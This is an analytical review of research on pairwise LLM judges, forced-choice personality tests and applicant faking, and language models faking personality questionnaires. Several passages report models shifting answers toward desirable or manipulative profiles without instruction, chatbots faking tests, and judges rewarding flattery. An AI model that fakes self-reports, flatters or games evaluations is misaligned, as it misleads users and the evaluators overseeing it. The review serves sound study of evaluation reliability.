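Even such small discrepancies matter if a leaderboard measures every model against one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Adding a known answer as an anchor is therefore a limited remedy. It can show whether a model meets a standard, but a ranking based on one anchor may depend on which anchor the developer chose. In versions that correct for answer length, the rank correlation with human votes rose from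 95.0% with a fixed opponent to 96.4% when the researchers compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings.

The Bradley-Terry model also implies that a third answer should not affect the preference between two others. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by having their two Llama 3 judges rank answers A and B together with C, then with D, and counting how often A and B changed places. With A and B listed first, this happened in 7.1% of samples for the large judge and 10.5% for the small one. With the third answer listed first, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between requests, which repeating the same list would reveal, but the extra answer does sometimes affect how a listwise judge ranks the other two.

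### Tests published in 2026

Cycle rates vary widely. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama 4 and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, yet a third to a half of the documents had at least one. The share of documents is much higher because eight summaries form 56 triples, and a single cycle is enough for a document to count. Some documents had many cycles, however. On its worst document, one Mistral judge produced them in 30.4% of triples, more than coin flips would on average.

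A newer test, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), found no cycles when six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. It presented each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie, which makes cycles less likely than in a test that doesn't allow ties. Many triples still violated transitivity in a milder way, where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. The rate of these violations ranged from 3.6% to 29.3%.

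A judge with a single, perfectly ordered scale would also produce these violations if it could not detect small differences. For example, if it calls a tie whenever two answers differ by less than 0.25 points, answers worth 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4 give two ties and one clear preference. The violations are therefore weak evidence against a single scale. They are also a weak guide to the final ranking. Gemma 3 4B had the most violations, but its rankings were still in fair agreement with human rankings, with correlations of about 0.67. Consistency on pairs that humans had rated far apart predicted good rankings much better.

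The strongest evidence against a single scale comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). Seven open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, made forced choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each option has one underlying value plus independent random noise of the same kind, and A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Preferences can break this rule without forming an outright cycle. The models broke it more than chance allows, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

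The researchers suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. A judge might do this if it sometimes gave more weight to accuracy and sometimes to tone. But such a mixture does not explain everything, because for Gemma 4 the analysis found only one ranking on three of the four tasks. The tasks also differ from grading answers, although choosing the funnier joke comes fairly close.

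Consistency is in any case only a minimum requirement. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure it within a set of verdicts with a coefficient from the statistics of paired comparisons:

ζ = 1 − (number of cycles) / (largest possible number of cycles)

Eight items can form at most 20 cycles, so one cycle gives a ζ of 0.95, and the 17 cycles in the Mistral judge's worst document give 0.15. Pokharel and colleagues also measure whether repeated runs produce the same ranking, because a judge that used a new random order each time would have a perfect ζ in every run. When they had models rank people for housing assistance and emergency care, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen produced the most stable rankings.

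Neither measure can detect a bias that a judge applies consistently. A judge that ranked answers only by how many compliments they contained would produce no cycles and the same ranking every time.

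## Studies of job applicants and instructed fakers

Research on forced-choice personality tests goes back to the 1940s. Psychologists have used two main methods to test how well the format resists faking. In experiments, they tell people to answer as an ideal job candidate would. In field studies, they compare real applicants with people who have nothing at stake, often employees who already have the job.

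Both kinds of study usually report score inflation as a standardized effect size, which is the average score of the motivated respondents minus the average honest score, divided by a standard deviation. An inflation of 0.5 moves someone with an average honest score to about the 69th percentile of honest scores.

### What each design can show

Experiments in which people are told to fake show how far they can raise their scores. Researchers give the same people the test twice, or assign instructions at random, so faking is the most likely reason for any difference. But real applicants may hold back because they worry about getting caught or think their honest answers are good enough, and an instruction to fake removes both reasons.

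Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, cite two older meta-analyses that show how much this matters. Both cover rating scales and the Big Five, the broad traits that most personality tests measure. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) collected experiments, and Birkeland and colleagues (2006) compared applicants with non-applicants. The experimental figures below come from studies in which the same people answered both honestly and while faking.

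| Trait | Inflation, instructed fakers | Inflation, real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Applicants inflated their scores a fifth to three-fifths as much as instructed fakers did. They mainly inflated their scores on conscientiousness and emotional stability, the two traits that matter in almost any job.

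A field study that compares applicants with employees shows what real applicants do, but it can't isolate faking, because the two groups are different people. If a company hires its more conscientious applicants, its employees' honest scores will be higher than the applicants', and the comparison will understate the faking. Employees may also take the test less seriously because they have nothing at stake.

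Some researchers avoid the first problem by testing the same real applicants twice. Hu and Connelly (2021) reviewed such studies in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*. Huber and colleagues instead had 652 online workers take a test of 15 work-related traits, either by rating statements or by choosing between the statements in 100 pairs. The researchers told some participants to fake. They offered others a chance at one of ten $10 bonuses if they had the personality employers wanted, but warned them that false answers could disqualify them.

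The instructed fakers raised their ratings by 0.81 on average and their forced-choice scores by only 0.27 or 0.28, depending on how closely the pairs matched. The bonus raised ratings by 0.13 and forced-choice scores by 0.04 to 0.08, and the difference between formats was no longer statistically significant. Since the bonus produced so little faking, the experiment couldn't show whether forced choice helps against the milder faking probably common among real applicants.

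### Three meta-analyses with different answers

Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, combined studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, simulated and real. They found an overall score inflation of 0.06, which would mean forced choice nearly eliminates faking. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, estimated the inflation at 0.41.

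Part of the difference may come from one large study. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, note that more than 120,000 of the people in Cao and Drasgow's analysis took TAPAS, a personality test developed for army selection. The supposedly honest group took it alongside tests that counted toward selection, and nobody told them that this one was only for research. They probably had as much reason to fake as the other group, so comparing the two would show little inflation even if everyone had faked. Martínez and Salgado also found that Cao and Drasgow had counted people twice if they answered both honestly and as fakers.

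A second reason is that averaging over all traits hides faking in a forced-choice test. With ipsative scores, every gain on one trait is a loss on another, so the average change in points is zero no matter how much people fake. Many forced-choice tests use looser scoring, but some of the trade-off remains. In experiments with ipsative tests where the same people answered both honestly and while faking, Martínez and Salgado found that conscientiousness rose by 1.27 and extraversion by 1.02, while agreeableness fell by 0.63. Such a test is a serious problem for an employer who wants conscientious staff, however small the average change. Cao and Drasgow themselves found more inflation on traits that were relevant to the job.

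Martínez and Salgado therefore reported each trait separately. They had 82 samples with 106,266 people, and corrected the figures below for measurement error.

| Design | Conscientiousness, quasi-ipsative tests | Conscientiousness, ipsative tests | Emotional stability, quasi-ipsative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, same people honest and faking | 0.49 | 1.27 | 0.61 |
| Experiment, different people | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
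| Real applicants | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

They concluded that quasi-ipsative tests resist faking best, and that faking is partly a laboratory phenomenon. Their numbers only partly support these conclusions. The contrast between 0.49 and 1.27 appears only in the first row, and the 1.27 comes from six samples totaling 366 people. In the other two rows, scores were more inflated on the quasi-ipsative tests than on the ipsative ones. Among real applicants, emotional stability scores were barely inflated, but conscientiousness scores were inflated almost as much as in the laboratory.

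The advantage of forced choice over rating scales also varies by trait. Before correction for measurement error, real applicants inflated their conscientiousness scores by 0.35 on quasi-ipsative tests, compared with an average of 0.37 in two meta-analyses of rating scales, one by Birkeland and colleagues. For emotional stability, the figures were 0.05 and 0.34. So forced choice may do little to reduce inflation of conscientiousness, the trait many employers care about most. However, the two sets of figures come from different tests, jobs and applicants, any of which could have produced or hidden a difference.

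Speer and colleagues avoided that problem by using only studies that included matched tests in both formats. Faking raised ratings by 0.75 and forced-choice scores by 0.41. For traits that were desirable in the context, the figures were 0.99 and 0.61. The forced-choice format therefore removes roughly 40% of the inflation, which is the best estimate of the format's own effect. The estimate is a weaker guide to how much real applicants fake, because it comes from comparing honest samples with faked ones.

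### Matching in practice

Some of the remaining inflation comes from poor matching, since many test designers don't match their statements for desirability at all. But strict matching leaves little room for the negative statements that help to recover trait levels.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* by building four forced-choice tests from the same 60 statements. Each test had 20 blocks of three statements, and respondents picked the statements most and least like them in each block. The desirability of each statement, on a scale of 1 to 5, came from an earlier study of applicants. For each test, the researchers averaged the gap between the most and least desirable statements across the blocks.

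About 2,150 people honestly answered one of the four versions and then rated the same statements individually. Three months later, 1,177 of them did both again. This time they named their dream job, explained why they wanted it, and imagined that the test would decide who got a final interview.

| Version | Average desirability gap | Blocks mixing positive and negative statements | Inflation when faking | Variance in outside measures explained, honest answers |
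|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.25 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 6 | 0.37 | 12.3% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 13 | 0.38 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 1.09 | 12 | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Ratings | – | – | 0.47 | 18.1% |

The version whose statements were worst matched in desirability was easier to fake than the rating scale. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice a difference in desirability more easily when a good statement appears next to a bad one. This matters for judge models too, because asking a judge to choose between a flattering answer and a plain one also pairs options that differ in desirability.

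Good matching had a drawback, however. Version 1 explained less of the variance in the outside measures, and its scores agreed less well with the honest ratings. The average correlation was 0.81 after correction for measurement error, against 0.91 to 0.94 for the other versions. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because many of the outside measures, such as helpful and harmful behavior at work, were themselves rating scales, which may favor ratings. For more objective measures such as education and wages, ratings explained 8.5% of the variance and the four forced-choice versions explained between 7.2% and 9.9%.

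Version 2 bears on the claim by Bürkner and colleagues that a block can't mix positive and negative statements and still be matched for desirability. It had twice as many mixed blocks as version 1 but almost the same average gap in desirability. A designer can achieve this by pairing mildly desirable statements with mildly undesirable ones. Li and colleagues recommend mixing no more than about 30% of the blocks, which seems a sensible compromise, although version 2 still had about 50% more inflation than version 1.

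Beyond a certain point, closer matching may not help much. Huber and colleagues found practically the same inflation whether the two statements in a pair could differ in desirability by up to 0.20 or only up to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues' average gaps varied more, from about 9% to 27% of the length of their scale. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but even Huber's looser condition was probably better matched than version 4.

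### How respondents find the wanted answer

How desirable a statement seems also depends on the job, and Frick noted such a difference between nursing and management. If a test designer gives each statement a single desirability value, applicants can exploit these differences.

Forced choice may encourage them to do so. A faker can raise every trait at once on a rating scale, but in a forced-choice test they have to choose which traits to score lower on. Participants in Huber and colleagues' experiment chose the ones that sounded least relevant to work. The figures below are for instructed fakers, and the forced-choice column shows the condition with strict matching.

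| Trait | Inflation, ratings | Inflation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Ambition | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Drive | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Structure | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Assertiveness | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Sensitivity | 0.52 | −0.21 |

Cooperativeness and sensitivity are both aspects of agreeableness. A study that measured only agreeableness would have averaged a large rise and a small fall, and missed most of the faking. Huber and colleagues suggest that employers could exploit this behavior by adding attractive but unscored traits, hoping that fakers will focus on those.

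An experiment with graded comparisons shows even more directly that fakers favor the more desirable statement. Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024), in *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, put two statements at opposite ends of a nine-point scale and asked which described the respondent better, and by how much. Okada and colleagues used the same kind of question in their questionnaire for language models. Participants first answered honestly, then read an advertisement for a project manager and answered again to maximize their chances of getting the job. They also rated how desirable each statement was for that job. The difference in desirability within a pair predicted almost perfectly how far the answers moved from the honest ones.

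*When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ* (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026) addresses disagreement among test-takers about what is desirable. Such disagreement can make statements unequally desirable even when a designer has matched them for one particular job. If one applicant thinks the job needs a calm person and another thinks it needs an ambitious one, no pair of statements about calmness and ambition can be equally desirable to both.

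Some applicants are also better than others at working out which answer the employer wants. A meta-analysis of 66 studies with 46,265 people found that cognitive ability correlated with personality scores in selection settings but not in others, which suggests that cleverer applicants fake more successfully. Huber and colleagues also gave their participants a test of emotional skill, which asked for the best response to emotional situations and can't be faked by someone who doesn't know the answer. Scores on this test had an average correlation of 0.16 with the relevant personality ratings when the ratings were honest and 0.27 when they were faked. The correlation with the strictly matched forced-choice test rose less, from 0.15 to 0.20. These averages cover only two traits, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a faked personality score partly measures skill at working out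 what other people want.

### Does less inflation mean better selection?

A format can reduce score inflation without helping an employer hire the right people. Suppose Ana's honest score for conscientiousness is 1.5, Ben's is −0.5, and there is one job. If both fake and add 2 points, Ana still wins, by 3.5 to 1.5. If Ana answers honestly and Ben fakes, adding 2.4 points, Ben wins by 1.9 to 1.5. Average inflation is lower in the second case (1.2 points instead of 2), but the employer chooses the wrong person.

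The second case is plausible. Schulte and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 60% of applicants alter their answers, and those who do differ in how much they alter them. An employer with one vacancy needs a test that ranks applicants in the same order as their honest answers would.

Pavlov, Maydeu-Olivares and Fairchild (2019), in *Effects of applicant faking on forced-choice and Likert scores*, had 180 psychology students in Spain answer 60 statements honestly in both formats. Three weeks later, the students answered again while imagining they were applying for a job as a human resources assistant. The researchers didn't tell them to fake, but asked afterwards how much they had distorted their answers, from 0 to 10.

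As usual, forced choice reduced score inflation, from a median of 0.87 for ratings to 0.62. But the median correlation between honest and applicant scores was 0.48 for ratings and 0.49 for forced choice. Among students who reported heavy faking, honest scores barely predicted applicant scores in either format.

Pavlov and colleagues then simulated two ways of hiring. In the first, they selected a fixed share of applicants, and forced choice was not significantly more accurate than ratings whether they took the top 10%, 20% or 50%. In the second, they accepted everyone above a fixed score. With a cutoff 1.5 standard deviations above the honest average, faking raised the share of students who passed by a median of 18 percentage points with ratings and 2 points with forced choice. However, many of the students who passed with forced choice when faking had not passed with honest answers. On several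 traits and cutoffs, ratings kept significantly more of the students who had passed honestly.

A developer who has a judge model pick the best of several answers is in the same position as an employer who hires a fixed share of applicants. Even if a new format reduces the extra points that flattery earns on average, the developer still has to check whether the judge picks better answers.

Pavlov and colleagues offered two explanations for the lack of improvement: their forced-choice scores were less reliable than their ratings, and the format may have led fakers to damage their scores on some traits. They also hadn't matched the statements in each block for desirability.

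The experiment by Schulte and colleagues makes low reliability a less convincing explanation. Their 573 participants answered either ratings or graded comparisons, and the graded comparisons were at least as reliable. Participants inflated their conscientiousness much less on the comparisons (2.04) than on the ratings (3.11). Both figures are very large, probably because the researchers asked for maximum effort and paid the four best fakers €50 each. Yet the comparisons recovered the honest order less accurately on three of the four traits.

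| Trait | Correlation of honest and faked scores, ratings | Correlation of honest and faked scores, graded comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The full test included many badly matched pairs, but the results were similar when the researchers used only the 50 pairs with the smallest differences in desirability. Even those pairs could differ by up to 1.17 points on a seven-point scale, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from much closer matching.

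Li and colleagues did find such a benefit. The average correlation between honest and faked scores was 0.81 for their best-matched version, 0.72 for ratings and 0.71 for the worst-matched version. However, these figures include a correction for measurement error, and an employer has to work with the scores as they are. The standard relationship is

observed correlation = corrected correlation × √(reliability when honest × reliability when faking)

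The forced-choice versions had an average reliability of 0.69 to 0.73 for honest answers and 0.67 to 0.71 for faked ones, while the ratings had 0.84 for both. These reliabilities imply an observed correlation of about 0.55 to 0.58 for the best-matched version and 0.60 for ratings. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over traits, but it suggests that measurement error would cancel the advantage of a forced-choice test this long. A longer test might keep the advantage.

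### Whether faked scores still predict performance

Scores are ultimately judged by how well they predict something an employer cares about, such as job performance. Psychologists call the correlation between the two criterion-related validity, or validity for short.

High stakes seem to reduce the validity of personality tests. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, found that validity was consistently higher when little was at stake than when a job was, in both matched and unmatched samples. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples and found average differences in validity of at least 0.05 across the five main traits. So there is some validity to recover,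 but these studies don't show that forced choice can recover it.

Huber and colleagues expected forced choice to have higher validity than ratings when participants faked, but they found no such advantage. When participants answered honestly, the average validity was 0.15 in both formats. When they faked, it was still 0.15 for ratings, and 0.09 or 0.14 for forced choice. The differences between formats were not statistically significant. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

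It is odd that faking did not lower the ratings' validity, because honest and faked ratings of the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.32. The researchers think the faked ratings measured something else. A single general factor accounted for 36% of the variance in honest ratings and 61% in faked ones, as if participants were describing one ideal employee instead of 15 separate traits. When the researchers removed this factor statistically, the validity of the faked ratings fell from 0.15 to 0.01. People who know what a good employee looks like apparently tend to be better employees. Huber told his employer, the research organization HumRRO, that this could still be a problem for a company that wants conscientious people and not just people who know how to appear conscientious.

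The faked forced-choice scores contained much less of this general factor, but their validity also fell, to 0.05 and 0.07, when the researchers removed it. So forced choice may have preserved a little more information about the separate traits, at least in this small sample.

The 2023 meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues is more favorable to forced choice. Across matched tests, the two formats had similar validity overall, but forced choice had higher validity when people faked. I expect this to outweigh one experiment with small groups. It is the best evidence that the format can help an employer choose among applicants, though it doesn't settle the question for every test.

 

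Scoring can matter more than format. *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures* (Fisher, Robie and colleagues, 2019) scored the same forced-choice answers in two ways, for 613 people in 11 samples. Traditional scoring gave an average correlation with job performance of 0.38. The Thurstonian model, which psychologists developed to fix the problems of traditional scoring, gave 0.00. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues got useful predictions from the same model, so this result doesn't discredit it. But a method that recovers trait levels well in simulations may still fail to predict how well people do their jobs.

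### Applicants' reactions

Many people dislike forced choice because it makes them reject statements that describe them well or accept ones that don't. Borman, Dunlop and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Reactions to Forced-Choice Personality Measures in Simulated Job Application Contexts*, looked for ways to improve these reactions by satisfying respondents' psychological needs. Schulte and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the format makes people react worse to a test.

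Employers have practical reasons to care how applicants react to a test. According to Li and colleagues, applicants who react well think better of the employer, are more willing to recommend it, and give better data.

Matching statements on desirability doesn't seem to make people dislike the blocks much more. In earlier interviews, people told Fuechtenhans and Brown that blocks mixing desirable and undesirable statements were easier and less tiring than matched ones. But when Li and colleagues compared reactions to their four versions, they found almost no differences. The one clear exception was that people who were trying to fake correctly thought version 2 was harder to fake than version 4.

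Graded comparisons may be more acceptable to respondents, since they can say they only slightly prefer one statement. But these comparisons can make a test much longer. Schulte and colleagues needed 119 graded comparisons to measure four traits, compared with 42 ratings.

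## Personality questionnaires given to language models

Researchers give language models personality questionnaires to compare one model with another, or to use models as stand-ins for human participants. The model rates or chooses statements about a person, as a job applicant does, so these experiments are the closest match to the research on faking.

### Better answers on a recognizable test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-item Big Five test and varied the number of items per request. Every request started a new session, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, with no instruction to make a good impression, its scores moved toward the desirable end on all five traits, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations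 of human scores.

Language models probably answer personality items differently in batches because several items together reveal what kind of test it is. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality test more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 was told that it was taking one, its answers to single items shifted about as much as when it saw five together.

In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) found the same pattern in four slightly newer models, including GPT-4o and o1. When given a whole health questionnaire instead of single items, the models reported healthier habits and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, with shifts of up to 1.3 human standard deviations.

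Some of GPT-4's shift may have been a habit of agreeing with statements. When Salecha and colleagues reversed the wording of every item, the shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured habits of this kind in 56 models. Their test included opposite statements such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". They described each rating as

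rating = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + bias + error

with a plus for statements like the one about worrying and a minus for statements like the one about keeping cool. A real trait pushes the two ratings apart, while a bias toward high numbers raises both. Among about 21,000 people, average ratings of the two kinds of neuroticism statement correlated at −0.82. Among the models, they correlated at +0.68. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models on the five traits, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so this was not just a tendency to please.

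A study of faking needs an honest profile for comparison, and these results suggest that a model's own ratings are a poor source for that profile.

### Fifty characters with known profiles

Okada and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the model a personality profile. They drew 50 sets of Big Five levels at random, with correlations between traits similar to those in people, and turned each set into a short description of a person, using trait adjectives with modifiers such as "very" or "a bit". The model had to answer as that person would. They tested nine models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families.

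Each model answered for every persona under two instructions, one to be as honest as possible and the other to present itself "in the best possible light". The same 60 statements appeared in two formats. In the first, the model rated each statement from 1 to 7 for accuracy. In the second, the statements came in 30 matched pairs, and the model marked which one in each pair described the persona better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

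These three pairs show how closely the statements matched on the 9-point desirability scale:

| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Respect others." | 9.00 | "Remain calm under pressure." | 9.00 |
| "Cut others to pieces." | 1.00 | "Dislike myself." | 1.02 |
| "Believe that others have good intentions." | 7.43 | "Can say things beautifully." | 7.62 |

The third pair has the largest gap in the questionnaire, 0.18 before rounding.

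When the questionnaire used ratings, telling the models to look good shifted every model's answers far toward the desirable end on all five traits. When it used matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. The reduction was largest for the models that had faked most on the ratings, although some models still shifted noticeably on the pairs.

Close matching may be easier to achieve for models than for applicants. The average desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.993, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings in a separate check on 100 trait words. People often disagree about which traits a job requires, but the two models' ratings of general desirability closely agreed, and the instruction to fake named no particular job.

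The size of the shifts is hard to interpret, and Okada and colleagues' comparison with human fakers is rough. They divide the average change in a score by the standard deviation of the changes, whereas studies of human fakers usually divide by the standard deviation of people's scores. Suppose faking raises a trait by 0.3 points on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The usual effect size is 0.3. But if nearly every persona moves by the same amount, so that the changes have a standard deviation of only 0.1, Okada and colleagues' measure is 3.

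A noisier questionnaire also makes the changes more variable, which lowers this measure even if the average change stays the same. But noise probably isn't the main reason for the reduction, because the average honest and faked profiles for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much closer together with pairs than with ratings.

### The cost of matched pairs

Random answers would also show no shift toward desirable traits, and language models may give such answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' survey choices were close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options.

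Okada and colleagues checked how well the honest answers recovered the personality profiles they had assigned to the models. Ratings often recovered the profiles better than pairs did, but with pairs most models still reached a correlation of at least 0.50 between estimated and assigned levels, which the researchers consider acceptable.

The test somewhat favored the rating format, because the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons between paired statements. Each trait had 12 statements in both formats, but each comparison had to measure two traits. A fairer test would use equal numbers of answers, or questionnaires that provide equal amounts of information.

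More pairs would not solve the whole problem, because these pairs contain little information about a persona's overall level. Pairs that mix positive and negative statements usually help with this, but if neuroticism is renamed emotional stability, all 30 pairs compare two positive statements or two negative ones. The 12 pairs that appear mixed all involve neuroticism, where a low score is the desirable one. For example, "Remain calm under pressure" is a negative statement about neuroticism but a positive one about emotional stability. Without truly mixed pairs, Thurstonian scoring can recover the overall level only to the extent that some statements depend more strongly on their traits than others.

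A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With neuroticism reversed, the traits of the personas had an average correlation of 0.31 with each other. Suppose a test measured perfectly how each trait compares with the persona's own average but revealed nothing about that average. Its scores would have a correlation with the true levels of about

√(1 − (1 + 4 × 0.31)/5) = 0.74

A perfect rating scale would reach 1. Much of the loss in recovery may therefore come from pairing good statements with good ones and bad with bad, rather than from models answering the pairs carelessly.

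The models may therefore have exaggerated as much as before, even though measured faking fell, because the format cancels any exaggeration common to both statements in a pair. Matching the statements is meant to do this, but it doesn't make the model more honest.

A small average shift also does not guarantee that faked answers still distinguish one persona from another. Okada and colleagues plot recovery figures against the shifts, but those figures come from honest answers. A model could respond to the instruction to look good by marking "about the same" for every pair. Its scores would rise for some personas and fall for others, with little average shift, but they would no longer contain any information about the persona. Similarly, when people faked their answers, forced choice reduced the inflation in their scores but did not preserve the order of their honest scores.

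### Choice without close matching

In an earlier comparison of the two formats, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) matched statements for desirability much less closely than Okada and colleagues did. They had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, rate 120 statements and also rank them in blocks of three. Statements in a block could differ in desirability by up to two points on a scale of 1 to 10, or about 22% of the scale's length. The largest gap in Okada and colleagues' study was about 2% of their scale's length.

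The researchers asked how well each statement fitted the model's nature as an AI, without assigning personas or telling the model to fake its answers. Both the ratings and the rankings produced a desirable profile in most respects, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. The exception was extraversion, which was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the rankings. Li, Shi and colleagues consider the lower result closer to the models' real characteristics. That may be right, since language models have no social life, but the experiment can't confirm it without a known profile for comparison.

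They also concluded that forced choice was more reliable than ratings, but their results do not show this, because the consistency index measures something different for each format. For ratings, where it ranged from 0.33 to 0.85, the index compares the average scores from positive and negative statements about the same trait, so a model that answered 4 to everything would get a perfect 1. For forced-choice rankings, where it ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, it measures how often the model keeps two statements in the same order when the researchers present the block in all six possible orders. A model that ranked at random would score about 0.66 on average, so the rankings were clearly more consistent than random.

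The contrast with Okada and colleagues suggests that matching the paired statements matters more than making the model choose between them. The comparison cannot establish this, because the two studies also used different models, tasks and scoring methods, and Li, Shi and colleagues did not measure faking. A direct test would give the same fake-good instruction with the same statements, once in closely matched pairs and once in loosely matched pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with people, who inflated their scores most on the worst-matched version.

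In a newer experiment that did not match the options, *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 1,000 everyday situations for each of three unpleasant traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating people for gain), narcissism and psychopathy. The model chose among four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. In the baseline prompt, the researchers promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them.

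In another condition, the prompt presented the test as part of an application to a psychological treatment center. Although the prompt contained no instructions on how to answer, most models chose fewer manipulative and narcissistic responses than at baseline, and all seven chose fewer psychopathic ones. When the test was instead for a job leading a reorganization that would hurt employees, most models chose more manipulative and narcissistic responses. Having the models choose answers from a list did not prevent either shift.

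The two jobs also show that a model's idea of a desirable answer can depend on the situation, as an applicant's does. Statements that are equally desirable for an adult in general might not be for a ruthless manager. Popa and colleagues did not test statements matched for desirability, so their results don't show how much distortion would remain after matching for a particular job. It is unclear how much of the shift was faking, because a model might interpret the job description as part of the character it should play.

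*GenPT* (2026) found a similar unrequested shift on ordinary questionnaires. When the prompt presented the test as part of a job application or a clinical assessment, answers about suicide risk moved in the healthy direction.

Studies of chatbots that help applicants cheat give less clear evidence about matching. Phillips and Robie (2023, *Can a computer outfake a human?*) had four chatbots fake two personality tests. GPT-4 outscored 99.6% of students on the test that people find easy to fake and 91.8% on the harder one, but most of the other chatbots struggled with the harder test. Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*) later found that ChatGPT did not consistently outperform people without coaching.

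*Faking Personality Assessment*, a review of this work by the test publisher Hogrefe, concludes that forced choice was generally harder for both people and models to fake. It describes the options as equally desirable, but its example pairs wanting better marks than other students with doing just enough work, and a faker can easily tell which sounds more conscientious. Forced choice may therefore make faking somewhat harder even when the options aren't well matched in desirability, perhaps because the task is more complicated. That complexity might hinder newer models less.

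### From describing a character to grading an answer

Okada and colleagues relate socially desirable responding to sycophancy. A sycophantic model gives the answer a particular user wants, while a model that fakes a questionnaire gives the answer society in general approves of. If the two have a common cause, a format that reduces one might reduce the other.

Their experiment differs from judging because the prompt told the models to fake, so the shift in the ratings shows obedience as much as bias. A developer worries about a judge that rewards flattery without being asked. Salecha, O'Malley and Popa, each with colleagues, all observed unrequested shifts, but they used ratings or choices between unmatched options. None of these experiments tested whether closely matched pairs prevent unrequested shifts.

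The assigned personas also made the task unusually clear-cut, because the model was given a description of the right answer and the researchers knew exactly how far its response was from it. A judge has to decide which answer is better without such a description, and even experts may disagree when two answers are close in quality.

A matched pair of questionnaire items also gives the model an honest reason to choose, because a persona can be more respectful than calm. A judge has no such reason to choose between a plain answer and a flattering one of equal quality. That choice is closer to the one in Popa and colleagues' experiment, where the options differed openly in how good they would make the model look. Okada and colleagues' result therefore gives little reason to expect that asking a judge to choose will remove its preference for flattery.

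Okada and colleagues' result is more encouraging for a developer who can rewrite both answers in the same tone before the judge sees them. But it doesn't show that the judge would then need to choose between the answers. They also had ratings of the same 60 statements, so subtracting the two ratings within each matched pair would show whether the effect of faking disappears there too. If it does, matching and subtraction account for the result, and a developer could get the same benefit by scoring the two rewritten answers separately.

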